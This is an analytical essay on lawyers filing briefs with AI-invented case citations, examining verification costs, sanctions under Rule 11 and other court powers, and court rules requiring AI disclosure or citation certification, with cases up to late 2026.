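*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. They made people respond more slowly, had two people search together and added common targets to the rare ones. Detection of the rare targets improved only when they inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but this also produced more false alarms. A law firm could copy the method by planting invented cases in practice briefs and telling staff which ones they had missed. False alarms would matter less there, since a second database search would settle most of them.

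### Several signatures and no check

Having several lawyers sign a brief often does not help catch invented cases, just as having two people search together did not help in Wolfe's experiments. In a suit reported in Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*, three lawyers signed motions with invented cases, but one had drafted the motions and the other two had played little or no part. In a Mississippi federal case decided in June 2026, out-of-state lawyers on both sides used AI without verifying the output, and each side's local lawyers signed the briefs without reviewing them, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

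A respected colleague's name can make a check seem unnecessary, or even rude. Rodriguez describes *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which Michael Cohen, the defendant, gave his lawyer three cases that did not exist. The lawyer put them in a motion, assuming they came from a highly regarded attorney who was also helping Cohen. In an Arizona benefits appeal, a contractor drafted the brief, and a supervising attorney told the lawyer who signed it that the arguments were "great" (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2025). The supervisor had read closely enough to criticise part of the legal analysis. A person can assess an argument well without looking up its citations, even though looking them up is easier.

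Suppose a lawyer working alone checks the citations 80% of the time, so 20% of the briefs go out unchecked. Now suppose three lawyers sign each brief, and each checks only 40% of the time because the other two could do it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody checks is 0.6³, or about 22%, slightly higher than with one lawyer. Three signatures also make the brief look safer to later readers.

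Giving one person the job avoids this problem but not the others. In a lawsuit against Amazon over supplement labels, a lawyer used an AI tool to "harmonize" drafts of a brief, and the tool introduced an invented citation. *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (Riley, 2026) reports that a fifth-year associate at Boies Schiller was assigned to check the citations and missed it. After a law clerk in his office drafted a response with AI, a Texas lawyer set a rule that is harder to follow carelessly, telling staff to hand over a printout of every cited case with the relevant passages marked. The printouts have to come from a legal database, where an invented case can't be found, because *Mata* showed that a chatbot can supply text that looks like a real case.

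Checking citations after filing takes far more work than checking them beforehand. After five lawyers at Butler Snow signed a motion with invented citations, the firm hired another firm to review the group's earlier filings in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. Twenty-eight attorneys reviewed more than 2,400 citations, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. At three minutes each, just confirming that the cited cases exist would take 120 hours.

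### Who bears the cost

Filers who skip the check don't consider the burden an invented case puts on everyone else. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a self-represented plaintiff in Mississippi cited one non-existent case and, after it was discovered, six more. Judge Michael Mills called it a "creation-response imbalance" that one party can produce a fake brief at the click of a button while the opponent and the court must work through its citations and legal points to find out which are true.

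Some opposing parties have calculated what fabricated citations cost them. Rodriguez gives the example of *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), in which a lawyer filed eleven papers with 28 false or misleading citations, half of them to invented cases. The defence spent $23,495.90 in fees and costs on these papers and the proceedings that followed. In *ByoPlanet International v. Johansson* (2025), which covered four related cases, the figure was $85,567.75. A federal court in Puerto Rico approved payment for 252.81 hours of lawyers' time in a dispute over a football league.

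The *Mattox* total comes to about $2,140 per paper. If every brief with an invented case cost the opponent that much, an unchecked brief from the better model, which has a 22% chance of containing one, would cost the opponent about $470 on average. The filer could have prevented that for $300. Skipping the check would therefore cost the two sides more in total, even when it saved the filer money. A typical invented citation probably costs an opponent less than in *Mattox*, which was a bad case and whose total includes the argument over sanctions. But the total also leaves out the judge's time and the risk that a false precedent influences a ruling.

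In all three cases the courts made the filer's side pay some or all of these costs, which puts them back into *S*. But courts do this only after somebody notices the false citations, so a filer who expects nobody to look can still ignore the costs.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Lawyers might also skip checks because doing them properly would leave little reason to use AI. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more time AI saves in legal practice, the greater the need to verify its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. He reasons that because the models have no built-in connection to the facts and users cannot see how they reach an answer, lawyers, who must be honest and not mislead the court, have to verify everything the models produce. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of AI research products sold to lawyers, had already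 warned that checking every proposition and citation by hand would undercut the promised savings. Yuvaraj calls his claim a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a practising lawyer's point of view, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long the work takes, though it gives no timings either. It also argues that lawyers already verify what juniors and experts give them, and that editing a rough draft is quicker than starting from nothing.

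*Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an Above the Law article that sides with Yuvaraj, gives the example of an AI system that does ten hours of a lawyer's research and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must then confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which the article guesses could take eight hours or more. Roughly, if each existence check takes three minutes, all 25 take an hour and a quarter, leaving six hours and 45 minutes for reading, or about 16 minutes per case. A lawyer who did only the existence checks would still save most of the ten hours.

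Three minutes may not be enough to check a citation to a case that does not exist. A reader who commented on the Slaw article pointed out that a lawyer can search for a long time without being sure that a case is invented, and Liu and colleagues also say that such searches can take significant time. At the 6.57% rate, an average of 1.6 out of 25 citations would be invented, which would add about three-quarters of an hour if each took half an hour to check. The filer can avoid this extra time by deleting any case that does not turn up quickly. An opponent or a judge needs to be surer before accusing someone of inventing a case, so the same check takes them longer.

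Yuvaraj's argument is therefore weak for checking that cases exist and stronger for reading them. Its strength there depends on what lawyers did before AI. If they would have read all 25 cases anyway, using AI doesn't add that work. The Slaw article claims that many litigators have long relied on summaries and recycled citations without reading the decisions, though the commenter, with more than 30 years in practice, had never seen this.

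*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction about lawyers' duties. A lawyer who can verify the output independently, for instance by looking for invented citations, must do so. When verification would take a lot of work, the lawyer may turn down the task, work without the tool, or use it only for the parts that can be checked. The lawyer may also verify everything anyway, or verify what is feasible and accept the remaining risk. In the ten-hour example, skipping the existence checks saves an hour and a quarter, while skipping the reading saves almost seven hours, so the reading is much more tempting to skip.

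## Sanctions after the fact

When a court discovers an invented case, it usually penalises the filer. The sanction is part of the loss *S* in the filer's comparison of costs.

### From discovery to penalty

*Safe Choice v. City of Cleveland*, a federal lawsuit in Ohio, went through every stage of the process. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer filed a brief for a security company that was suing the city. About two weeks later, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the city told the court that four of the cases in the brief did not exist and that some quotations did not appear in the opinions she cited. The court could not find the four cases and gave the lawyer until September to supply copies or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases.

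The judge then called her to a hearing to explain why the court should not hold her in contempt for disobeying its order. She first offered three other cases with slightly different names, or from different courts and years. She did not confirm that she had drafted the brief with AI until the judge asked, and she then acknowledged that she could not find the four cases. In October the judge ruled that she had broken the federal civil rules and ordered her to pay $7,500 within 30 days.

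In most cases, after someone notices the error, the judge issues an *order to show cause*, which requires the filer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. After the filer responds, the judge decides whether the filer broke a rule and, if so, what penalty to impose.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge John Bush describes an order that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sent to two Tennessee lawyers in a dispute over a fireworks show. They had to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority in their briefs, highlight each quotation, say who wrote the briefs and whether they had used AI, and explain how they had checked the citations. To comply with such an order, a filer has to do the check they skipped earlier and confirm that each authority exists. The two lawyers refused, calling the order void because no judge had signed it and accusing the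 court of harassment.

### The powers courts use

Rule 11 is the usual basis for these sanctions in the federal trial courts. Rodriguez traces how its standard has changed. The original 1938 rule allowed sanctions only for bad faith, and courts rarely applied it. In 1983 the Supreme Court switched to an objective test of whether the filer had made a reasonable inquiry, and made sanctions mandatory. Critics said that this discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments and led to many side disputes about sanctions. The 1993 version kept the objective test but made sanctions optional again, and limited them to what is enough to deter a repeat.

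Judges can also use several other powers, which differ in what the judge must find and what the filer may have to pay:

| Power | What the judge must find | What the judge can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, at the opponent's request | No reasonable inquiry | A penalty paid to the court, the opponent's legal fees, or steps such as training |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | No reasonable inquiry in most regions, something worse in others | The same, except for the opponent's fees |
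| Section 1927, a federal statute | A lawyer dragged out the case unreasonably and vexatiously | The extra costs and fees that this caused |
| Inherent power, which courts have without any statute | Bad faith or conduct equivalent to it | Fines, fees, disqualification from the case and other penalties |
| Rule 38 of the appeals courts | A frivolous appeal, even an unintentional one | The opponent's fees and up to double costs |

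Separately, disciplinary authorities can reprimand lawyers, suspend them or take away their licences. Judges often refer lawyers to them.

In *Whiting* the Sixth Circuit needed two of these powers because Rule 38 let it award fees and costs, but it also wanted to fine the lawyers. For the fines it used its inherent power, which required a finding of bad faith. Bush found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by trying to win with invented law when they could not win under real law, and noted that they had failed to explain themselves.

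### The 21-day wait and the bad-faith test

Since 1993, a party seeking Rule 11 sanctions has had to send its opponent the motion and wait 21 days before filing it. If the opponent withdraws or corrects the faulty paper in that time, the party cannot file the motion.

Rodriguez illustrates the problem with two imaginary lawyers. Hal files a brief with invented cases, and his opponent, Hillary, spends time discovering that they are fake. Hal withdraws them within the 21 days, pays nothing and has little reason to work differently next time. Hillary could instead expose the cases in her own brief, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*, but she would then lose the chance to recover her fees under Rule 11. The waiting period therefore weakens an opponent's financial reason to look for fabrications, even though she can still expose them.

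Rodriguez lists 50 federal decisions from June 2023 to November 2025 on whether to sanction lawyers under Rule 11 for AI fabrications. The court started the proceedings itself in all 50. The waiting period does not apply when a court does this, but some federal appeals courts require a stricter test. According to the official notes to the 1993 rule, judges will ordinarily act on their own initiative only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Most appeals courts still ask only whether the lawyer acted reasonably. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct close to contempt. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, requires actual bad faith, partly because the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the paper.

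*United States v. Cohen* shows what this test can excuse. A lawyer cited three invented cases in a motion, wrongly assuming that they came from a respected colleague. His client, Michael Cohen, had got them from Google Bard, a chatbot that Cohen took for "a super-charged search engine". The prosecutors opposed the motion without pointing out that the cases were invented. After formally joining the case, the colleague told the court that she could not verify them.

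In *United States of America v. Michael Cohen* (2024), Judge Jesse Furman believed the lawyer's account. He called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but held that he could not impose a sanction under Rule 11, Section 1927 or his inherent power unless the lawyer had acted in bad faith. In the Second Circuit, a lawyer who honestly trusted someone else's research may therefore avoid a sanction that the judge proposes.

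Courts applying the test have excused few lawyers so far. Eight of the decisions on Rodriguez's list come from courts in the Second Circuit, and two of those imposed no sanction. Of the 42 decisions from other courts, three imposed none. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What courts have imposed

Fines under Rule 11 have mostly been small. In Rodriguez's tables they range from $250 to $7,500 per lawyer. Judges imposed or recommended a fine in 31 cases, and the median total per case was $2,000. If $2,000 was all a filer stood to lose, the chance of detection would have to be above about 68% for checking to save money for the $300-an-hour lawyer with 20 citations from the better model.

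Fee awards tend to be larger. The eight in the tables with a known amount range from $1,485 to $85,567.75, in *ByoPlanet*. The text of Rule 11 allows such awards only when an opponent has asked for sanctions, but courts made them in proceedings they had started themselves, sometimes relying on other powers as well. One Michigan judge preferred that the money go to the party most directly injured.

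Some penalties in 2026 were much heavier. In *Whiting*, on 13 March, the Sixth Circuit fined the two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay double costs and the city's legal fees for all three appeals. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts those fees at more than $30,000. It also describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, decided in Oregon on 30 March. The court imposed a $15,500 penalty and ordered an out-of-state lawyer to pay more than $80,000 of the defendants' fees and a local lawyer to pay more than $14,000. The total was about $110,000. The court also permanently dismissed the claims of the lawyers' clients.

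The next day, federal courts in Alabama ordered fee payments of more than $47,000 in one case and more than $55,000 in another. The UIC Law Library chose these cases because they stood out, so they do not show that the typical penalty has risen as sharply.

Other penalties affect a lawyer's ability to work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco removed three Butler Snow lawyers from the case. According to the case tracker Legal AI Governance, she also reported them to the regulator in every state where they held a licence, and made them show her order to all their current clients and to the opponents and judges in their pending cases. She did not sanction the firm, whose written AI policy dated from 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she saw the firm's repeated warnings as a reason a fine and reprimand were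 not enough for the lawyers.

On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended the lawyer from *Safe Choice*, only partly because of the invented cases. She had also neglected other clients, and a couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute. Court News Ohio reports that she had agreed to pay the $7,500 penalty at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

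The best-known English decision is *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025, in which the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five invented cases in a claim against a local council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court described responses ranging from public criticism to referral to the police. It decided that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, and it referred the lawyers to their regulators.

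### Owning up

How a lawyer behaves after the discovery can matter a great deal. For *After the Hallucination* (2026), Adam Feldman took from Charlotin's database 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers. To study the lawyers' responses, he used a stricter sample of cases with a clear AI connection, a final outcome and enough information about what the lawyer did next. Nearly every incident with a serious original error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or made further errors after being warned, and much less common when they promptly admitted the problem.

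Some of this difference may arise because lawyers who confess early tend to have done less wrong. A lawyer who cited one invented case has less to hide than one who cited twenty, and could expect a lighter penalty even without confessing. The sample also leaves out lawyers who corrected a brief before any judge wrote about it. If most of them went unpunished, confessing helps more than Feldman's cases suggest.

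*Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* (2026) was the first New York appeals decision on sanctions for AI misuse. Lorenzo Rovini recounts in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (2026) that a homeowner's opening brief cited six invented cases. After the bank objected, his side blamed citation and formatting mistakes, then cited more. Five filings cited at least 23 invented cases in total, more than half of them after the objection. The court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fabrications and also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

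Courts also expect lawyers to say exactly what went wrong. *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* describes a June 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling, *Lnu v. Blanche*, involving a lawyer who had repeatedly denied using AI. The court held that replacing an invented citation with a real one does not correct the original false statement unless the lawyer discloses that the first was invented. In July the Tenth Circuit rebuked a lawyer who filed a correction only after judges had asked about the citations at a hearing. By contrast, the local lawyer who avoided the $3,000 sanctions in the Delaware matter had taken responsibility for the errors, according to Law360.

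Leniency for candour gives a filer who has been caught a good reason to tell the truth, which saves the court and the opponent time. But it also lowers the expected penalty for filing without checking, because a filer can plan to apologise if anyone notices. A court could avoid this by charging every filer who cites an invented case for the time others spent on it, and adding a further penalty for concealment.

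### Whether sanctions deter

Several judges have said the sanctions are not working. In May 2025 an Indiana federal judge wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". In *Johnson*, Manasco reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Bush gave the fact that cases kept occurring as one reason for the $15,000 fines in *Whiting*.

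The counts seem to support them. Federal courts dealt with 367 cases of AI-related errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, according to UIC Law Library. Some lawyers also reoffend. One of the two lawyers in *Whiting* had been publicly censured in 2017 for a lack of candour towards a court. While the two were still writing their appeal briefs, a federal trial court suspended the other for five years for lying to it.

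However, a rising count does not show that sanctions have no effect, because nobody knows how high it would have been without them. Growth in AI use can push the count up even while each filing becomes less likely to cite an invented case. When judges deal with invented citations, they also see only the filers whom earlier sanctions failed to deter, not the lawyers who read about *Mata* and started looking up every case.

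Repeat offenders are weak evidence too. They were rare among Pfefferkorn's cases. The lawyer with the most cases had all of them within 30 days, which left little time for a first penalty to work. But most of the cases were recent when Pfefferkorn collected them, so other lawyers may have reoffended since.

Filers had also had few penalties to hear about before the surge of 2025. Up to the end of 2024, Rodriguez's tables include only three cases in which a federal judge fined a lawyer under Rule 11 for AI fabrications, with fines totaling $9,500. These few modest fines did not prevent the surge, but the heavier penalties of 2026 are too recent to judge. A direct measure would be whether lawyers now check more of their citations, but Garner points out that no bar survey tracks this.

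In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and that the effect comes mainly from the likelihood of getting caught. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters much crime. If the same holds for fabricated citations, courts would gain more from having someone look up the cases in every brief than from doubling the fine in the few matters that come to light.

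The comparison with crime has limits. A $2,000 fine is far milder than a long prison sentence, so raising it might have more effect than adding years to a sentence. Neither more certain nor more severe sanctions will deter a filer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases. Garner compares sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful only while the cameras keep catching people.

### Proposals to change Rule 11

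Rodriguez believes that sanctions can work if Rule 11 makes them more certain, quicker and more costly. He proposes four changes:

1. The committee that advises on the federal civil rules would say what counts as a reasonable inquiry into AI output. At a minimum, a lawyer would confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and review the arguments. Lawyers could not delegate this duty to a colleague or a machine.
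2. Judges acting on their own initiative would apply the same reasonableness test as when an opponent asks for sanctions. This would end the Second Circuit's bad-faith test.
3. The 21-day wait would no longer apply to invented authorities. The opponent would have to swear to the efforts made to find them, and the judge could still take a prompt withdrawal into account when choosing the penalty.
4. Judges could award the opponent's fees even if the opponent had not asked for sanctions.

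The second change would make a penalty more likely once someone has found an invented case. In *Cohen*, the lawyer admitted that he should have reviewed the cases, so Furman could have sanctioned him under a reasonableness test.

The third and fourth changes could also make discovery more likely, because opponents would have a better chance of being paid for checking. In the previous section's inspection game, doubling the filer's loss left the share of briefs with an invented case at 20%, but doubling the inspector's gain from finding one, from $500 to $1,000, lowers the share to 10%. A fee award raises both the filer's loss and the inspector's gain, while a fine paid to the court raises only the loss. This assumes that the award more than covers the opponent's work. If it only repays the hours spent, the gain is smaller, and an opponent who expects the filer to be unable to pay has little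 reason to check.

The strongest reason for caution is that compulsory sanctions, after 1983, led to complaints about discouraged arguments and endless side disputes. The Second Circuit gave a similar reason for its bad-faith test, fearing that lawyers would withhold legitimate papers if judges could punish honest misjudgements. Rodriguez replies that lawyers do not need invented cases to argue forcefully for their clients. His reply works well for the third change, which covers only non-existent authorities, but is less convincing for the second and fourth. His draft would apply those two to every Rule 11 violation, including legal arguments that a judge merely considers unreasonable. Limiting them to invented authorities would meet most of the objection.

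### Filers without a lawyer

Rodriguez writes about lawyers, but Rule 11 also covers self-represented litigants, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Heavier penalties could hurt these litigants most, because a $20,000 fee award that is a serious loss for a law firm could ruin a person who couldn't afford a lawyer.

Rule 11 is already harsher on self-represented litigants in one respect. If a party has a lawyer, a judge cannot fine the party for a legal argument that lacks a proper basis, because that is the lawyer's responsibility. A self-represented litigant can be fined for such an argument. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man to pay $10,000 after he cited 22 fabricated cases. A California court imposed the same amount on a lawyer who cited a similar number. Rovini lists the Missouri filer as an attorney, but he was representing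 himself.

Excusing every self-represented litigant would leave their opponents to pay for dealing with the invented cases. Judges can take some account of the filer's situation, because Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances". They could warn a litigant after a first invented case, explain how to look up citations for free, and impose costs if it happens again. This would suit people who did not know the risk, but it would do less to deter someone who knows that the first invented case brings only a warning. Courts would also have to keep track of earlier warnings, including those given by other courts.

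## Rules requiring disclosure or certification

Courts can sanction a filer for an invented case only after someone has found it. Since 2023, many courts have also tried to intervene earlier by requiring filers to make a statement about AI or about their citations when they file.

### Two kinds of statement

A disclosure rule requires filers to say whether they used AI, which doesn't establish whether the cited cases exist. But a judge or opponent who sees the declaration may be quicker to look up the citations, making any fabrication in that filing more likely to be caught. Writing the declaration may also remind the filer that AI output needs checking.

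A certification rule requires filers to state that the cited authorities are real, or that someone has checked them. If a cited case turns out not to exist, the court can hold the signed statement against the filer. A filer who has skipped the check must do it, lie, or sign without reading. In the earlier comparison, a false certificate adds to the filer's loss *S*, while disclosure mainly affects the chance of detection.

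Many courts combine disclosure and certification by having filers certify either that no AI was used to prepare the document or that a human verified what the AI wrote. Only filers who admit to using AI therefore have to say that they checked anything.

### From one judge to three hundred

Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal trial court in northern Texas, issued one of the earliest certification orders on 30 May 2023, five days after Schwartz admitted in *Mata* where his cases had come from. Filers had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that someone had checked any AI-drafted text against traditional legal databases, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025).

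In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for every brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* reproduces the wording, under which a filer who had used AI would certify that all generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis", had been reviewed. Lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. The court dropped the plan in June 2024, reasoning that using AI does not excuse conduct the appellate rules already punish.

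By the end of 2025, at least 300 trial judges had adopted orders or local rules on AI, according to National Law Review. Some required filers to disclose which tool they had used, and others required a certificate that someone had verified every citation. Judge Sharon Coleman in Chicago banned the use of AI to draft memoranda. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) points out that a lawyer could obey that ban and still file invented cases by researching with a chatbot and typing in the citations by hand. The Illinois Supreme Court advised its state's judges not to require disclosure, but the advice was not binding, and several Illinois judges require it.

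The federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii each adopted one rule for the whole district. Nebraska's rule, in force since December 2024, requires filers to certify either that they did not use AI or that "a human signatory of the document verified the accuracy of all generated text". In a case described by Ropes & Gray, a plaintiff used AI and left the certificate out. The judge declined to strike the brief because it did not substantively misrepresent the law, but warned the plaintiff that doing this again could lead to sanctions.

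Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains AI-generated content. The court has promised not to hold the declaration itself against the filer. Few courts publish compliance figures, but according to Canadian press reports, only a handful of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration. If even 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated text, there should have been about 280 declarations. It is difficult to believe that Canadian litigants hardly used AI that year, so nearly all of those who used it probably did not disclose it.

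With compliance that low, a court gains little from checking declared filings more closely. Suppose a court receives 300 AI-drafted briefs, 30 of which contain an invented case. If one in ten of the AI-drafted briefs is declared, and declared briefs are as likely as the others to contain an invented case, a judge who checks every declared brief will find three of the 30. The judge will probably find fewer, since people who obey the disclosure rule are likely to be more careful.

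### The rules of 2026

Florida departed from the either/or design. Several of its judicial circuits had issued their own AI orders, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced this "patchwork" with an amendment to the statewide rule on signatures. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule text does not mention AI. An accompanying order bars local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, though they may still warn people about the risks. Within days, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) withdrew that circuit's AI order.

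Florida's new clause on authorities is stricter than the certification signers already made. They vouched that there were good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualification, so a lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real, as the one in *Cohen* did, has still made a false representation, although the judge may choose not to punish it. The scope of "accurately cited" is less clear. It plainly covers a case name paired with the wrong number and probably covers a wrong pinpoint, but it might not cover a real case that does not support the point.

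Most other courts that acted in 2026 tied the duty to the use of AI. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges required filers to verify independently all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. The Tenth Circuit is the first of the thirteen federal appeals courts to adopt an AI rule. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the court's September draft, which asked filers who had used AI to certify that a human had checked that every authority exists, that the quotations are right, and that the citations and legal analysis are reliable. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to verify their filings but that the court kept receiving unverified AI-assisted ones. Henderson describes the final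 version, posted on 20 November, as covering authorities and quotations in filings that use AI.

The Oklahoma City Focal's *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* (2026) reports that courts in two Oklahoma counties require AI-drafted filings to be verified. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes a plan to extend that federal district's AI verification rule, which applied only to self-represented litigants, to everyone. Pennsylvania was still considering a statewide rule in November, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026).

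| Court | Whose citations the rule covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | Every filer's, with or without AI | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| Connecticut state courts | Those from generative AI | Adopted in 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | Those in filings that use AI | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Oklahoma and Canadian counties | Those in AI-drafted filings | Adopted by late November 2026 |
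| Eastern District of Texas | Those from AI, now for lawyers too | Extension set for December 2025 |
| Pennsylvania state courts | Those from AI | Under consideration in November 2026 |

A rule that depends on AI also has to define it. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, a local rule in California, begins its definition of AI with technology that lets computers "reason, learn, and act" in ways that typically require human intelligence. Read literally, that covers much of the software lawyers use, including the research databases in which a careful lawyer would check citations. A narrower definition misses tools that produce citations but that nobody thinks of as AI. The federal judiciary's wider attempt to write rules for AI has met the same difficulty, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are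 close to shelving it.

### State v. Smith

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted that the cases were fictitious and that she had not checked them sufficiently, but she could not explain where they had come from. She told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court never established the origin of the citations. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them from the brief, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

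Her denial may be true. She could have copied the citations from someone else's notes or an old draft, without knowing that a chatbot had produced them. She could have found them with an AI research tool and written the passage herself. The denial could also be false, like one the Nebraska Supreme Court had heard a few months earlier in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal. The husband's lawyer in that case filed a brief with defects in 57 of its 63 citations. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that he denied using AI. He later admitted it, according to Jimenez, and the court suspended him in April 2026.

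Nebraska's federal certificate did not apply to the *Smith* brief, which was in a state court. If it had applied and the lawyer was telling the truth, she could have honestly certified that she had used no AI, without having to state that she had checked the cases. The same is arguably true if she used AI only for research, because the certificate refers to "drafting the document". If she was lying, the certificate would have been false, but somebody would have had to prove that she used AI. Under Florida's wording, she would have certified something false by signing in all three situations, and a search for the two cases would have been enough to show it.

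A rule that depends on AI use therefore also requires finding out whether AI was used, which is much harder than checking whether a case exists. Often only the filer knows whether AI helped to write a paragraph, and the Stanford study of complaints found that detection software is unreliable. The Nebraska court avoided this question in both matters. In *Prososki*, it held that a lawyer's duties are the same "whether using AI or not", as quoted by Legal AI Governance.

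### What the rules could add to existing duties

The usual objection to all these rules is that they repeat what Rule 11 already requires of lawyers, whether or not they used AI. National Law Review's 2026 article argues that having to sign another statement will not deter a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11, and that a court discovers a breach only after the false citation is on file. In both of the journal's articles, the preferred alternative is to make filers link or attach the cases they cite.

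A rule that repeats an existing duty can still help filers who, like some of the lawyers caught so far, do not know that AI programs invent cases. If the rule mentions invented cases, it corrects that mistake for anyone who reads it. A lawyer who regularly practises before a judge will see an order on the judge's web page, but a self-represented litigant is more likely to see a sentence printed above the signature line of a court form. Florida's neutral wording has a small disadvantage here, because a statement that authorities "exist" may puzzle someone who has never heard that a computer can make them up. The state's courts can explain this in separate warnings, which the order still allows.

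Certificates can also make fault easier to prove. If the lawyer in *Cohen* had been required to certify that he had personally looked up each case, he would have had to do so or knowingly lie, and lying would have been much closer to the bad faith that the judge did not find. This works only if the certificate describes an act, because a lawyer who never looked can sincerely declare that the cases exist, but not that he looked them up. Florida's statement is easy to disprove, but a lawyer can sign it in good faith without checking. Nebraska's describes an act of checking but exempts anyone who says they used no AI. A court could combine the strengths of both by requiring every filer, whatever tools they used, to state that they had looked up every cited case.

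Disclosure can make honest AI users look bad, a problem that courts avoid if they require certification from everyone. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI for their work. None of the experiments involved judges reading briefs, but a lawyer might reasonably worry that a judge would react the same way, or that a client would ask why the bill was so high. Canada's promise not to hold a declaration against the filer is meant to reassure people, but it also removes much of the point of the rule, because a declaration raises the chance of detection only if somebody treats the declared filing differently. If judges look harder at declared filings, careless filers have one more reason not to declare.

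The objection has less force when a court singles out someone who has already filed invented cases. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, in December 2025, the Tenth Circuit found that a self-represented plaintiff's brief cited eleven non-existent decisions. Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice* reports that the court ordered her to include a statement under penalty of perjury in all her future filings there, apparently about her use of AI. Clerks know from such an order whose citations to look up, and they can do that regardless of what is in the statement.

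It is unknown whether these rules reduce invented citations. The number of cases grew to more than 716 by the end of 2025, but AI use was growing too, so the increase doesn't prove that the 300 orders had failed, although National Law Review's 2025 article treats it as proof. Courts with orders could also have more cases than other courts even if the orders helped, because judges are more likely to issue an order after seeing an invented case. Florida offers a better test, because some of its circuits had AI orders before 15 June 2026 and others had none, and on that date all of them came under the same rule. Researchers could sample briefs from both groups of circuits, before and after that date, and look up the citations. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

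### Whether signing makes people honest

For several years, psychologists seemed to have found a simple way to make signed statements more effective. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012) that people lie less on a form if they sign it at the top, before filling it in. In one laboratory experiment, participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. In a field experiment with an insurance company, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

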